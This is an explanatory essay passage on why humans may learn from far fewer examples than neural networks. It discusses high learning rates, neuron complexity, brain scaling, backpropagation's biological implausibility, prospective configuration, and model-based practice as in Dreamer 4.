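In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen suggests that the brain may use roughly the ordinary learning rule with very different settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters. Developers usually keep the rate low enough for stable training and train on huge amounts of data, and the resulting models memorise a great deal. Branwen proposes that the brain is instead an enormously oversized network trained on a small, varied set of examples at a very high learning rate.

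Large steps keep pushing the network out of any solution that depends on exact parameter values. It can settle only in a solution that tolerates these disturbances, and Branwen expects such solutions to rest on general rules. Two effects inspired the idea. In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described the "catapult", in which a high learning rate first sharply raises the error and then leaves the network in a more stable region. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which small networks that had memorised examples of modular arithmetic, the kind of adding we do on a clock face, suddenly began to solve unseen examples correctly after much more training.

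A learner of this kind would perform badly until late in its training and remember few particulars. Branwen connects this with people's inability to remember early childhood and with children's development in stages. Such a learner should also be hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Branwen proposes training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates, then testing them on arithmetic and on classifying small images.

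Branwen rates the essay's idea "unlikely". Kim's result fits part of it, since oversized models needed much stronger regularisation (anything that discourages a network from memorising) than developers normally use. But Kim's largest model was some 70,000 times smaller than a brain, and the gains were small. Childhood amnesia is weak support, because Branwen set out to explain it and other explanations exist.

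If the idea were right, Sutskever and the people who credit brain size would both be partly right. It would also fit Patel's suggestion that evolution found good settings for learning.

### What does one neuron compute?

Counting a synapse as one parameter may underestimate the brain's capacity. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large nerve cell from the cerebral cortex, predicting its output from its input to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

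Sutskever raised this possibility with Patel, but it has little bearing on how much data a learner needs. Even if every synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, the scaling law implies that the data needed would fall by a factor of at most about 8.5. Simulating a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. An exact simulation of a light switch would need many equations, though the switch has only two positions. The complicated behaviour of Beniaguev's cell comes mostly from its shape and its receptors, so it doesn't show that the cell has more adjustable parameters to learn with.

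Complex neurons might make learning faster. If each branch of a cell detects a different combination of inputs, learning may only need to change one branch, without disturbing what is stored in the others. That would be a difference in the learning rule, which Beniaguev's networks did not test because they imitated a cell whose synapses stayed fixed.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count the cells in a brain by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei in samples of the liquid. In a 2012 review, she called the human brain "a scaled-up primate brain". It has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its weight. Rodent brains become less densely packed with nerve cells as they grow, so a rodent with that many would need a brain weighing more than 30 kilograms.

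Other animals have simple versions of many human abilities, such as a sense of approximate number and some memory for sequences. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that a general increase in how much information the brain can handle turned these into counting, grammar and logic, without a separate adaptation for each. If so, people probably don't have a learning algorithm that monkeys lack.

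In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever showed a graph on which brain weight rises more steeply with body weight in humans and their extinct relatives than in other mammals, and offered it as a sign that biology can find a new way of scaling. But the steeper line could mean only that these relatives evolved larger brains without much larger bodies.

Size can't fully explain fast human learning either. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion nerve cells in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Differences in brain size among people also matter little. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled the research in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop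 severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school. The scaling law predicts this for a learner that is already far too large for its data, because the size term is close to zero and halving N hardly changes the total.

Sutskever compares people with machines, so his argument can still hold if people share their learning algorithm with every monkey. But then the algorithm alone isn't enough to make a monkey learn a new skill quickly. The baboons that learned to recognise English words needed tens of thousands of trials, and mice need about 10,000 to learn which way to turn a wheel. On that view, people learn school subjects better than baboons because of capacity, language and other people's knowledge, and "better machine learning" would describe only an advantage that brains in general have over neural networks.

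### Why the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation

Neural networks work out how to adjust each parameter by backpropagation, which sends the error backwards from the last layer to the first. Each unit's share of the blame is the sum of the blame on the units it feeds, weighted by the strength of its connections to them and adjusted for how strongly it was responding to its own input. Finally, each connection changes according to a simple product:

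change in connection = −learning rate × blame on the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

Backpropagation can calculate how much each connection contributed to an error, through hundreds of layers, in about twice the time it takes to compute the answer. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to work this way. The error would have to travel back along connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, but synapses run one way, and no known mechanism keeps a separate return path matched to them. The brain would also need to separate computing from correcting and coordinate changes across many layers at once, and neuroscientists have found little evidence of either.

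The objection about matching connection strengths is weaker than it first seemed. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn well when errors are sent back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to make the random feedback useful. But on hard tasks, such as recognising objects in a large and varied set of photographs, such methods have mostly lagged behind backpropagation.

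The brain's use of a different rule is therefore no evidence that its rule is better. Branwen points out that researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949 and that none has clearly beaten backpropagation. According to the LessWrong post, these rules solve problems that computer chips don't have, such as slow, noisy signals that can't travel far. A better way of adjusting parameters is also unlikely, according to the post, to explain a gap of many thousandfold, since researchers have searched for one for a decade. Adam, a method from 2014, is still widely used, and newer methods such as Muon have brought modest improvements.

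### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, spent years looking for the brain's alternative because he assumed it was better. In 2023 he changed his mind. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us," he said.

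Hinton's argument is about knowledge per connection and Sutskever's is about knowledge per example, so both can be right. GPT-4 may have stored more knowledge in each parameter than a brain stores in each synapse, but it had also read thousands of times more than any person could. Hinton had pointed out years earlier that the brain faces a very different problem. We have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for a few billion seconds, so we have tens of thousands of synapses for every second of life. A learning rule that is good at compressing trillions of words into a small network may be poor at learning as much as possible from a few hours of experience.

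He also argued in 2023 that people no longer seem to have a special gift for learning from a few examples, because a large pretrained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input. The models that matched people on *ARC-AGI-3* support this claim, at least for learning that lasts only as long as the session.

Hinton added that thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. Brains can't do this, and people can only share knowledge through slow channels such as speech. Learning in parallel saves time, but it doesn't reduce the total number of examples the copies need.

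### Settling first, learning second

The best-developed proposal for a brain-like learning rule that needs fewer examples is prospective configuration, published in 2024 by Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues. In backpropagation, the connections change first, which changes the network's activity the next time it sees a similar input. In prospective configuration, the network first settles into the pattern of activity that would fit both its input and the right answer, and then its connections change to make that pattern more likely.

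In predictive coding networks, an older idea about how the brain works, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the units adjust their activity to minimize the total prediction error. Each connection then changes using only information from the two units it joins. In 2017 Whittington and Bogacz showed that such a network can closely approximate backpropagation. Song and colleagues found that the rule can do better than backpropagation when the units' activity changes a lot before the connections do.

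Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ears are injured and it hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. It should learn to stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose that seeing the river excites one hidden unit, which predicts both, and that all three connections have a strength of 1. Backpropagation weakens two connections, the one from the hidden unit to the sound and the one from the river to the hidden unit. Weakening the second also weakens the expectation of the smell. The connection from the hidden unit to the smell doesn't strengthen to make up for this, because the smell prediction was right.

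With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at an activity of two-thirds, the best compromise between the 1 predicted from the river, the 0 that would match the missing sound, and the 1 that would match the smell. At that level the smell prediction is too low, so its connection grows stronger in the same step that weakens the other two. If we adjust the learning rates so that one step of either rule lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.85, backpropagation also lowers the bear's correct expectation of the smell from 1 to 0.92, while prospective configuration lowers it only to about 0.97, roughly a third as large a drop.

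A learner that damages less of its existing knowledge needs fewer examples to repair the damage. Song and colleagues trained small networks on simple images and control tasks, and prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation when the networks saw one example at a time, had few examples, or had to learn one task after another. It also reproduced the results of several learning experiments on people and animals more closely. Developers usually average the corrections from many examples before they change a network, which hides much of backpropagation's disadvantage, but people have to learn from events as they happen.

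This is the clearest existing case of what Sutskever may mean by better machine learning, a rule that would learn more from each example whether the subject is algebra or smells. But the gains in these experiments were far less than thousandfold, and the networks were tiny by current standards. Settling also takes many rounds of computation for each example. Nobody has trained a large language model this way, so we don't know whether the advantage would grow or shrink with size.

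### Learning inside an imagined world

Byrnes looks for an explanation in how the brain uses its experience. Most reinforcement learning of language models is model-free, meaning the models learn only from the scores of their actual attempts. A model-based learner also builds a world model and can practise inside it. Model-free learners can need far more experience. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, had no learned model of the game to practise in. By the LessWrong post's estimate, it studied 18 years' worth of human games and then played 13,300 years' worth against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in under a year.

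Byrnes thinks that the undiscovered method behind people's advantage is model-based, and he guesses that a program using it could learn as much as a person on "one consumer gaming GPU". He concedes that another explanation is coherent, in which brains are like language models with 100 trillion parameters and learn from less data because of their size. He rejects it because brains keep learning all their lives, plan with a model of the world, and never learn by pure imitation as a language model does in pretraining, and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He declined to go into the neuroscience in that discussion. The other differences are real, but listing them doesn't show which ones let people learn from less data.

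Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, is good evidence that imagined practice saves data. According to the LessWrong post, the researchers trained a model on 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play to predict what happens next in the game. A program then practised entirely inside that model's predictions. It was the first program trained only on recordings to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play. Only 100 of the 2,500 hours needed a record of the player's key presses, because the model could learn most of how the game works from video alone.

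Dreamer 4 is also evidence against Byrnes in one way, since it achieved this saving with known methods, a transformer and ordinary backpropagation. But 2,500 hours is more than five months of waking life, and the program found a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. A new player with a few hours' practice and some advice can do better. As with EfficientZero V2, which beat people at many Atari games after two hours, the known methods work best inside one small world. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge of learning to drive from general experience.

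He also doubts that imagined practice belongs in the comparison. A person playing chess in their head stops paying attention to the outside world, so the imagined game takes up time they could have spent gathering new data. A computer can run millions of imagined games while the real one is paused. If human imagination ran in real time, dreaming for eight hours every night would add only 50% to the sixteen waking hours.

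When rats rest or sleep, cells that were active along a route through a maze often fire again in the same order, many times faster than the rat ran. If people replayed their experience at 20 times normal speed all night, eight hours of sleep would equal ten days of waking experience. The true figure must be much lower, since such replays fill only a small part of the night. Replay could therefore reduce the experience people need severalfold, but not by a factor of thousands.

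Language models already have something like an imagined world. According to the LessWrong post, pretraining gives them an implicit model of how things behave, though developers can't easily separate it out and train inside it. When a reasoning model works through the consequences of a move in words before making it, it uses this implicit model. GPT-6 Astra did this when it solved the *ARC-AGI-3* games in fewer moves than people. Developers rarely have their models imagine the consequences of actions during training, partly because running a real program to check an answer takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting the result.

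Dreamer 4, ensembles and synthetic text all use more computation to learn from less data, and the post's author expects most future data savings to work the same way. Byrnes thinks the brain needs less of both, and a rough calculation supports him. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. At that rate, 105,000 waking hours by the age of eighteen come to about 4 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, by the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, and used 1,500 times as many words as Patel's estimate for a person. An eighteen-year-old can do a great deal that GPT-3 couldn't. But Carlsmith considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and at the top of that range the brain would have used 100 times as much computation as in this estimate, enough to learn from a lot of imagined experience.
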